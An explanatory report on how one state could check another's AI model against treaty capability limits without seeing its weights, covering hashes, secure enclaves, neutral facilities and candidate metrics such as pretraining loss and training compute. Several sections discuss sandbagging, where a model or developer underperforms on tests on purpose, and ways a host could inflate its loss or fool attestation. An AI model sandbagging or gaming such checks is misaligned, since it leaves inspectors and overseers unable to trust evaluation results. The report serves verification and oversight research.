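# Checking a declared AI model against treaty capability limits without disclosing its weights

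## What a capability limit requires an inspector to establish

A capability limit is a ceiling, set in an agreement between states, on what an AI model may be able to do. The inspector is the party that checks whether each side keeps to the limit, and the host is the state or company that owns the model. Arms control inspectors can count missiles, but an AI model is a file, and the limit concerns how that file behaves when a computer runs it. The host does not want to hand the file over. Researchers call this kind of checking verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define it by its purpose, which is to give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations.

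A model consists of weights and code. The weights are a long list of numbers that training adjusts gradually until the model does its tasks well. The code is the program that combines an input with those numbers to produce text or actions. It is short by comparison, and a competent engineer can often rewrite it. The weights are the product of the computing power, data and staff time the owner paid for, so anyone who copies them has, for practical purposes, the model.

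In an invented example, State A declares a model with one trillion weights. Each weight is stored at 8 bits (one byte), so the whole file is one terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. A treaty between State A and State B, the inspecting state, sets the limit at a 20% success rate on a secret suite of 500 tasks, so the model may solve at most 100 of them.

A has several reasons not to give B its model's weights. According to Harack (2026) in *AI Verification*, companies fear that rivals will learn the insights behind their lead, and states fear that other states will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. A capability limit adds another reason, because if B received a copy to inspect, B would then have the capability that the treaty was meant to restrain.

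B also has secrets to protect. Harack gives the example of a test of what a model knows about biological weapons, where writing the questions may itself require dangerous knowledge. A host that knows the questions can also prepare for them. Under a capability ceiling, A passes by scoring low, so if it learned the 500 tasks, it could train the model to fail them while leaving the underlying skill intact.

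### What a matching fingerprint proves

B's first problem is to know that the file under test is the one A declared. Cryptography has a cheap answer, the hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file:

1. A runs the full terabyte through a public hash function. With the common SHA-256 standard, the output is 256 bits long, whatever the size of the file.
2. A gives B this short string when it declares the model. B cannot work back from the string to the weights, and A cannot feasibly construct a different file with the same string. The string therefore acts as a commitment: A has fixed its choice of file without showing it.
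3. On the day of the test, the computer that is about to run the model hashes the file it has loaded.
4. B compares the two strings. If they match, the declared file is present. If A has altered even one of the trillion weights, the strings will look unrelated.

Even if the arithmetic is right, A could cheat in two ways. A could rig the computer to load a weaker model and still print the expected hash, so B needs some reason to trust the machine that computes it. A could also load the right weights but run them with code that weakens the model, for instance by cutting off its reasoning early. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose hashing the code along with the weights and having the chip sign the result with a built-in private key. An inspector could then compare the signed hash from the test with one from the data centre where the model normally runs, to check that both used the same weights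 and code.

So a matching hash establishes a model's identity but not its capability. Any file has a hash, whether it contains a terabyte of random digits or a model that would solve 400 of the 500 tasks. Hashes do not measure similarity either. Changing the last digit of one weight would leave the model's behavior almost exactly the same but change its hash completely.

Reading the weights would not help much either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that many properties of the most capable models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers, and that techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are inadequate for proving those properties to others. B cannot determine a model's success rate by reading its weights, so B has to run the model to learn what it can do.

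### Running the model without showing it

An evaluation runs a model on tasks and scores the results. The score depends on both the model and how hard the tester works to bring out its best performance. This work, called elicitation, includes writing better prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser or a place to run programs, allowing it more computation per task, and training it a little further on similar problems.

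Suppose A's model solves 60 of the 500 tasks, or 12%, when given each task once in a plain prompt. That is well under the limit. A more determined tester then gives it software tools and ten attempts at each task, and it solves 130, or 26%. The weights and the hash are the same in both runs, but the model complies with the treaty in the first and violates it in the second. The treaty's drafters would have to decide how much elicitation counts. If the limit applies to the best performance anyone could get from the model, B must also judge whether its testers have come close to that.

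The test also has to bring A's secret weights and B's secret tasks together on one computer. Most proposals rely on a secure enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-protected part of a computer that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code and data it has loaded.

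For A and B, the test would go roughly as follows. Engineers from both states read the test program line by line and agree on it. A submits its weights and B submits its tasks, both encrypted. The two sides release the keys only after the hardware attests that it has loaded the agreed program and nothing else. Inside the enclave, the program hashes the weights, checks the hash against A's declaration, runs the 500 tasks, and outputs one number, or perhaps only a pass or a fail. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes this as mutually reviewable code running on mutually private inputs, with each side learning nothing about the other's input beyond the final results.

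Harack sees an advantage in using a program instead of a human inspector. A person who has seen something secret will remember it, and no one can prove they have forgotten it. Both sides can examine a program down to the byte to check that it keeps and transmits only what the job requires. The inspection designs differ on where to put the machine and who should guard it, but nearly all try to provide some form of this assurance.

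### Three conditions, one of them unlike the others

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for a model evaluation that one state could accept from another. There must be confidence that the model under test is the model of interest, such as the one the host has deployed or the one produced by a declared training run. Both sides must be able to protect their sensitive information. And the test must measure the property it is supposed to measure.

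They regard authenticity and secrecy as nearly solved in theory, at least for basic evaluations, but have doubts about the hardware. When they wrote, in 2024, NVIDIA had not designed the confidential mode of its AI chips to withstand advanced physical attacks, and AI chips had not gone through the years of hostile testing that would justify much trust in them. They expect that if existing chips have irreparable flaws, it could take several years to get the seemingly simple guarantees that the right model is under test and that nothing leaks. Harack, writing in April 2026, thinks the current technology is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also doubts that it is secure against every state-level attacker.

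That gap is serious for a treaty between great powers, but it is a familiar kind. Engineers can specify what a chip must withstand, hire people to attack it, and redesign it when an attack succeeds. Scher and Thiergart describe the work as mostly narrow technical problems.

They describe effectiveness as a complex and long-term scientific endeavour. It would remain difficult even if B had everything it could ask for on the other two counts, so that A handed over the terabyte with proof that it is the declared model, and neither side minded what the other learned. B would no longer need an enclave or a hash, and could try any prompt and any tool for as long as it liked. Its estimate would improve, but would still be only the highest score its testers had managed to reach so far. If the model solves a task, B knows that it can, but if it fails, B knows only that this attempt failed. To check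 a treaty ceiling, B needs an upper bound on what the model can do, and tests supply evidence only for a lower bound.

Scher and Thiergart list several reasons why the highest score so far can understate a model's capability. The evaluators may lack resources or sufficient access to the model. Someone may discover a new way to draw out its abilities after the test. The model may also be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, whether its developer arranged this or the model does it on its own. Scher and Thiergart would like a proof that a test has elicited enough of a model's abilities even when the developer or model is sandbagging, but they concede that such a proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

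A capability limit is also harder to verify because State A wants its model to score low. An AI company that publishes a test score normally wants a high one, so the tester can count on its help in getting the best performance out of the model. Scher and Thiergart observed that outside evaluations in 2024 rested almost entirely on trust that developers were not working against the evaluators. An inspection between rival states has to assume that the inspected state is working against the inspectors.

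More effective elicitation also makes A's secrets harder to protect. It may involve training the model further or examining its internal activity while it runs. Both give the inspector's program deeper access to the weights and make it harder to specify in advance which code is acceptable and what information may be released. If B only asks the model 500 fixed questions, without access to its internals, A's secrets are easier to protect, but a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

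These checks cover only the declared model, so a state could pass every test and keep a better model in another building. Scher and Thiergart would look for undeclared models partly through ordinary intelligence work, because they expect that a much stronger system would tend to have visible effects on a country's economy or armed forces. They note that its use in cyber operations or further AI development might not be visible. These exceptions matter because a state might well want a secret model for exactly those purposes.

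### Where the politics stands in December 2026

No treaty in force limits what an AI model may be able to do. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that the United States and China would set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, at Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement covers who makes decisions and does not limit what a model may be able to do. At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Singapore has proposed a framework convention on AI safety at the United Nations.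 Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks it is too late to ask for a pause and would rather build institutions that can set safeguards and standards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026).

The closest thing to an agreement with outside checking is a domestic one, the White House Accord. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Each company agreed to put robust internal controls in place, to work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether those controls function, and to set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes these steps as voluntary. Trump called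 the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open making the steps law later. The auditor would assess whether a company's controls work as the company intends, but State B needs to know whether a model exceeds a ceiling, and none of the steps the article lists sets one. All the companies that signed are American, so no foreign state has opened anything to inspection under it.

Pressure for something stronger has come partly from inside the industry. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They worried that AI systems might soon take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, while competition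 kept each company and country from slowing down alone. By July 29, more than 1,200 people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Two months later, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

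The employees' statement doesn't specify what quantity such tools should measure. The invented treaty between A and B uses a success rate on tasks, but some proposals base the limit on the computation used to train a model, or on the model's average error in predicting text.

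## Which quantity a treaty could cap, and how well each tracks capability

A treaty could cap a model's success at tasks, its combined score on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), its error in predicting text, or the computation used to train it. Each quantity is easier to measure precisely than the one before, but measures less directly what the model can do. Task success relates closely to the abilities a treaty's drafters fear. Most of the public argument in late 2026 concerns the error in predicting text, which researchers call pretraining loss, because OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November that AI companies base shared limits on it.

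### Success on specific dangerous tasks

A treaty of this kind would list harms, such as help with making a biological weapon, and set a ceiling for each. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a method in which novices simulate an attack's core steps, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's contribution.

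Small trials of this sort give imprecise estimates. Suppose the treaty lets a model add at most 10 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, and B recruits 80 novices. Of the 40 who work without the model, 4 succeed (10%), compared with 10 of the 40 who use it (25%). The model seems to add 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +31, so B cannot tell whether A has broken the limit. B would need about 850 participants in total to reduce the margin of error to 5 points either way.

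An automated suite is much cheaper. On A's 500 tasks, a score of 20% has a margin of error of only about 3.5 percentage points. But the suite measures what the model does alone, which may differ from what a person could do with the model's help.

The two methods also differ in how much the host must reveal. An automated suite can run inside an enclave that releases one number. In a trial with novices, participants spend hours reading the model's answers and will remember them, and some of those answers may be dangerous in themselves. Both methods require A to supply the finished model and its usual tools.

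A low score may reflect weak elicitation or sandbagging rather than a lack of skill. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that all rules triggered by capabilities depend on accurate evaluations, and judges that evaluations are not on track to fill that role. A list of tasks also covers only the dangers its writers anticipated.

### A combined benchmark index

An index tries to measure general ability instead. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on one scale. In a common version, a model of ability $\theta$ facing a test of difficulty $d$ has an expected score of

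$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

where $a$ sets how sharply the score rises with ability. Take a test of difficulty 140 with $a = 0.1$. A model at 130 would score about 27% on it, one at 140 would score 50%, and one at 150 about 73%. The method works backwards from many such scores to find the abilities and difficulties that fit them best.

A model can be scored on the index without taking every test, so B could replace a leaked set of questions without changing the treaty limit, provided enough models have taken both the old tests and the new ones. According to the companion notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's in-house version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and overlaps too little with public data for its scores to be directly comparable with Epoch's. Two states that each computed the index from their own tests could therefore disagree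 in good faith about whether a model complied.

The scores are also imprecise. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a treaty set the ceiling at 155, the model would pass on its central score, but B would have no good reason to trust that result.

To measure the index, B would run the tests on the finished model inside an enclave, and it would face the same doubts about low scores as with dangerous tasks. Because the index is an average, a model with exceptional skill in biology and mediocre skill elsewhere could stay under the limit. The index also needs tests that are hard for models near the limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* raises the possibility of moving to previously unsolved problems, since existing tests are becoming less able to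 show what a model cannot do. But unsolved problems would be awkward to use in a treaty because nobody knows in advance how hard they are.

### How to compute pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents, which produces the base model. Later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, reward it for solving problems and behaving as a useful assistant. Pretraining loss measures only the base model.

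The model reads text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the recipe: look up the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over the text. For $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

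$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. A perfect prediction adds nothing, so lower is better. Perplexity is $e^L$, and many writers call $L$ "log-perplexity".

This is convenient for an inspector to measure. B supplies text that the model cannot have seen, such as recent unpublished documents, and the enclave runs the model over it once and outputs an average. B doesn't need clever prompts, tools, or hazardous questions.

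The declared model, which is the one people use, has been trained with reinforcement learning, so its weights, and therefore its fingerprint, differ from the base model's. A would have to submit the base model as well, and B would need evidence that the declared model was trained from that base model and not from a better one that A had not disclosed.

### Why the loss needs converting to bits per byte

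The formula averages over tokens, but developers split text into tokens differently. The sentence "The inspectors left." is 20 bytes long, counting spaces and the full stop. Model X splits it into 4 tokens, roughly one per word, while Models Y and Z split it into 8 smaller tokens.

| Model | Tokens | Probability given to each correct token | Loss per token | Total bits | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
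| X | 4 | 1/16 | 2.77 | 16.0 | 0.80 |
| Y | 8 | 1/4 | 1.39 | 16.0 | 0.80 |
| Z | 8 | 1/5 | 1.61 | 18.6 | 0.93 |

X and Y predict the sentence equally well, each giving it a probability of 1 in 65,536, but Y's loss per token is half of X's because Y splits the sentence into twice as many tokens. Z predicts the sentence worse than X does but still has a much lower loss per token. A treaty that banned models with a loss below 2.0 per token would allow X and ban Y and Z.

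The remedy is to divide by something that does not depend on the model. If the text has $B$ bytes,

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N \times L}{B \times \ln 2}$$

The factor $\ln 2$ turns natural logarithms into bits. On this measure X and Y tie and Z comes last, as it should.

Davidmanheim (2026) raised this problem within hours of OpenAI's proposal, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He objected that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. The calculation is indeed easy, but it corrects only for how each company splits text into tokens. Both sides must also measure on the same text, because legal prose and computer code are not equally predictable. At present, each company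 uses its own text.

### What OpenAI measured and proposed

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. He therefore wants to track progress in prediction itself. He published OpenAI's figures for 13 base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's internal code kept out of training, although they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

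KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main loss values with the capabilities Pachocki associates with them. The middle column here converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
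| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities in the last range, but he does not know what they will be and concedes that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. This uncertainty is the best argument for capping loss rather than relying on a list of dangerous tasks, because a cap on loss might catch a danger that no one had listed. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

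Models may reach this range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the later rate, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

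That fit deserves some caution. OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this is possible but doubts it. He also relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens.

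Choosing the loss limit would also be difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The pairs in the table are observations made after the fact. Pachocki notes, in KIberblick's account, that no one knows how low loss can go. Loss has a floor because some text is unpredictable however good the model is. A fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only a tenth if it were 0.20. Equal steps in a treaty's limits could therefore permit very unequal steps in capability.

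Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the plan would require safeguards before each step up. In a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. These proposals are for companies, but if states A and B adopted a rising ceiling, they would need to agree on both where it starts and what evidence would raise it.

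### Similar loss, different capability

The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Thezvi observes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. A 2023 treaty that froze loss at GPT-4's level would have allowed almost all of that progress.

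Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the centre of his reply on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. Because each company measures in its own units, only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. He then set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures:

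| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three rows differ by 22 points at practically the same loss. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140, a smaller spread. The last row is worse for a treaty, because a cap at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which scores 12 points higher.

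*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, not an upper one. B needs an upper bound to confirm that A's model is within the treaty limit. A low loss would be a reason to suspect the model, but a high loss would not clear it.

This failure to reflect reinforcement learning is the first of three drawbacks Kaplan gives, according to oaoage's summary. Another is that developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. He also worries that a cap on pretraining alone would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability.

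The discrepancy also runs in the other direction. OpenAI's loss has improved much faster since early 2026, but two capability indices show no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have offered a hypothesis to explain this, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The researchers' note has had less review than METR's usual research.

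Kaplan's examples show that the gap exists but not how large it is in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate it in November 2026 with models whose weights anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. He measured the loss of each base model on web text, code and miscellaneous documents, all more recent than anything the models had seen, and corrected for differences in how they split text. Then he fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a finished model's score on Epoch's index from its base model's loss and its release date:

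$$\text{index score} = c + b \times \text{loss} + g \times \text{release date}$$

The relevant coefficient for a treaty is $g$, the yearly gain among models with equal loss. Ivanov found a gain of 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at equal loss was 52% of the overall gain, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

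The formula explains about 90% of the variation in scores, and the result barely changes with the type of text. This is evidence against the complaint that OpenAI's curve reflects only a growing emphasis on code in training. But the sample is only 19 models, and some alternative analyses, such as looking at one developer's models alone, changed the estimate more than the type of text did. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models, particularly if a cap left later training as the only way to improve them.

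The estimate also implies that a cap on loss would weaken over time. A model held at exactly the permitted loss would gain about seven points a year, roughly the width of the confidence interval on Gemini 3 Pro's score. To hold capability under a fixed ceiling, a treaty would have to raise the permitted loss each year, forcing each new base model to be weaker than the last. If the aim is only to slow progress, Ivanov thinks halving the pace might be the right amount.

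Kaplan would replace a single cap on loss with several measurements. According to Faisal, these are a capability index for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors working inside the companies would check them. This would fix the biggest weakness of a loss cap, but it would also bring back the doubts about whether low scores can be trusted, which a loss cap was supposed to avoid.

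### How a host could raise its loss on purpose

Under a loss cap, State A would want its loss to look high. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities that matter. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some correct tokens, but it could still be extremely capable.

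This happens because the loss is logarithmic, so a confident mistake raises it sharply. Suppose a text has ten points at which the next token is one of two options. Model P gives the correct token a probability of 45% every time, so it always favours the wrong one, and its average loss is 0.80. Model Q gives the correct token 99% nine times and 0.001% once, and its average loss is 1.16. A treaty that banned models with a loss below 1.0 would ban P and allow Q, even though Q favours the correct token nine times out of ten.

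*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this mathematically. A more confident model scores better on perplexity only if it is also more accurate by a matching amount, so the model with the better perplexity is not always the more accurate one. A host could exploit this by training its model to be extremely certain about a few harmless things, such as the spacing in a document.

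Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage on a known set of text is trivial, but he thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives. B could make sabotage harder by keeping the text secret and having the enclave check whether a few tokens account for most of the error. B could also have the enclave measure how often the model's first choice of token is correct. Each extra check adds code for A to approve and reveals more about the model.

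### Training computation

Of the four quantities, computation is the least directly related to what a model does. It is counted in arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb estimates the total for pretraining as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. If State A trained its trillion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens and used every weight to process every token, the total would be about 6 × 10^25 operations.

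B can check this without seeing the weights, by counting chips and hours. Suppose A's data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity. It performs 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and would need about 174 days for the whole run. A has to reveal where its chips are, how long they ran and what sort of work they did. That information is sensitive, but it reveals neither the model nor B's test questions.

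Training computation is only a loose guide to capability, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to do more with the same amount. According to Faisal, Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. If the computation needed for a given result fell to a third each year, then after four years a training run at a fixed limit could match one that would have needed 81 times the limit when the treaty began. For this reason, a METR employee, speaking personally and quoted by thezvi, thought perplexity a much better basis for limits than computation.

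The most detailed draft treaty still caps computation. In 2025, Aaron Scher and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need monitoring.

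They preferred capping computation to capping tested capability largely because of timing. An inspector can count operations before and during a run and stop it at the limit, whereas a capability test needs a finished model, by which time a dangerous one may already exist. They also didn't consider tests dependable enough to support a ban. The separate threshold for further training also addresses Kaplan's main objection to loss as a measure, since reinforcement learning uses computation even when it doesn't change the loss.

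The ban starts well below the scale of recent leading models, so it would stop harmless runs along with dangerous ones. The low threshold leaves a margin for better methods that get more capability from the same computation, and the draft also restricts research into such methods. Stein-Perlman makes a related argument for capping computation rather than limiting the models themselves. Under limits on models, developers keep accumulating better methods, and if another country steals those methods, the restraint probably ends suddenly.

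A's data centre would cross the ban's threshold in under three days, so an annual visit would be no use and B would have to monitor the chips continuously. The weights file also doesn't record how many operations training took, so a hash of it cannot show whether the number was 10^23 or 10^26. A developer can also get a strong model with little compute by starting from someone else's weights or by training on a stronger model's answers. For any model that A trained before monitoring began, B would have no count and would have to run the model to learn anything about it.

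## Proposals for inspector-run tests: enclaves, neutral facilities and visits

Most of the evidence on inspector-run tests between rival states comes from design studies, which set out on paper how a test would run and what equipment it would need. These studies show what a small group of specialists considers feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 authors, including Aaron Scher. Miles Brundage worked on both that report and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

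The proposals fall into five types. If State B wants to confirm that State A's model solves no more than 100 of B's 500 secret tasks, B could test the model in a secure enclave in A's data centre or at a neutral facility. B could also send inspectors to A, re-run a sample of the tests that A has already done, or leave the testing to an AI system that both states trust.

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of most of these in November 2024. "High" means they know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means some innovation is necessary, which fewer than 200 experts could probably supply in a year. "Low" means a method is politically intractable or technically very difficult. They also estimated how many years each method would take to design and put in place, counting from the start of the effort rather than from 2024. The estimates assume that governments are as determined as the United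 States was after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Scher and Thiergart call this assumption very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

### A secure enclave in the host's data centre

In this arrangement A's weights never leave its building. B has to know that the file in the test is the model that A actually uses, so the check begins before the day of the test:

1. A runs its model in an enclave during normal use as well, and the chips send B a signed hash of the weights and code.
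2. For the test, A loads its weights and B sends its encrypted tasks. The hardware attests that it has loaded the program both sides approved, then hashes the weights and code again. If this hash differs from the one in normal use, the test stops.
3. The program runs the tasks, gives both sides the agreed result, and erases the tasks and the model's answers. A keeps its weights.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a treaty could require every deployed model to run in an enclave that makes this comparison. To link the model to a declared training run, B could also have part of the training repeated and check that it produces the same weights.

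Requiring the tested and deployed models to have identical hashes would cause problems, because developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart propose a signed version history, which could show that the deployed model descends from the tested one with only small changes.

A also has to let B's 500 tasks into its data centre without reading them, and may worry that B has hidden something in them that serves another purpose. Harack and colleagues recommend work on "meta-evaluations", which are ways to show that a secret test does what its owner says. The short output also protects A, because a program that can release only "pass" or "fail" can reveal little else.

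Scher and Thiergart rate enclave tests as Medium, at one to four years, and give the same rating to the proof that the tested and deployed models match. When they wrote, the enclave mode on NVIDIA's H100, then a leading AI chip, worked only on a single chip. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so A's one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them. The single-chip limit looks temporary, because by 2025 Harack and colleagues expected NVIDIA's next chips to encrypt the fast connections between chips, which most AI hardware could not yet do.

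The more lasting worry is that A owns the building and can take the hardware apart. If A extracted a chip's private key, it could sign any hash it liked. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a condensed version of Scher and Thiergart's report, still warned that existing chips might not be secure against well-resourced states.

### A neutral facility

Moving the test elsewhere takes away A's control of the building. Harack and colleagues propose that A and B together build, inspect and guard a data centre in a third country. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed.

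The move makes it harder to know which model is under test. A turns up with a file, and B has not seen where it came from. Scher and Thiergart mention this as a weakness of neutral sites. Harack and colleagues deal with it by collecting evidence in A's own data centre first:

1. While A trains or uses the model, equipment that both sides have inspected produces commitments to the weights, the code and the other data involved. The equipment could be the enclave functions of A's chips, or network devices that hash the traffic between machines. B receives the hashes and nothing else.
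2. A sends its encrypted weights to the neutral facility, and B sends its encrypted tasks. If the site has no outside connection, couriers can bring the files and deliver the keys separately.
3. A computer at the facility decrypts the weights and hashes them. The hash must match one of the commitments from A's data centre, which a substitute model would not.
4. The approved program runs the tasks, and both sides receive the result.
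5. The facility deletes the weights and the tasks.

A will care a great deal about the last step, deletion, because a complete copy of its model has been in a building it does not control alone. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes one way to prove that the weights are gone. An inspector fills the computer's entire memory with random data, then requests pieces from unpredictable places and times the replies. Random data cannot be compressed, so if the right answers come back fast enough, the memory has no room left for the weights. For a group of a few hundred AI chips, Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks.

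Harack and colleagues also describe a stricter version for newly trained models. As the finished weights leave the training computers, the hardware encrypts them with one key from A and one from B, so neither side can open the file alone. The encrypted file goes to the neutral facility for testing, and B hands over its key only after the model has passed. A could not use the model before the test, and would have to train it again if it abandoned the treaty. A also risks B withholding its key over a disputed result.

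If a program's result is unclear, human assessors could examine the evidence inside the facility. Harack and colleagues would let an assessor send out one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside. Afterwards, the assessor might have to avoid government and AI company jobs for some years. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most situations.

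Scher and Thiergart rate a neutral facility as Medium, at one to six years. Better chips could take a long time, but they think lower-tech measures might work sooner if governments wanted them enough. Staff could live on site with little outside contact, and the facility could limit how much data leaves the building. Such a limit protects a large file much better than a small one. At 1,000 bits a second, A's weights, which come to 8 trillion bits, would take about 250 years to leak, while B's 500 tasks, at 1,000 bytes each, would take a little over an hour.

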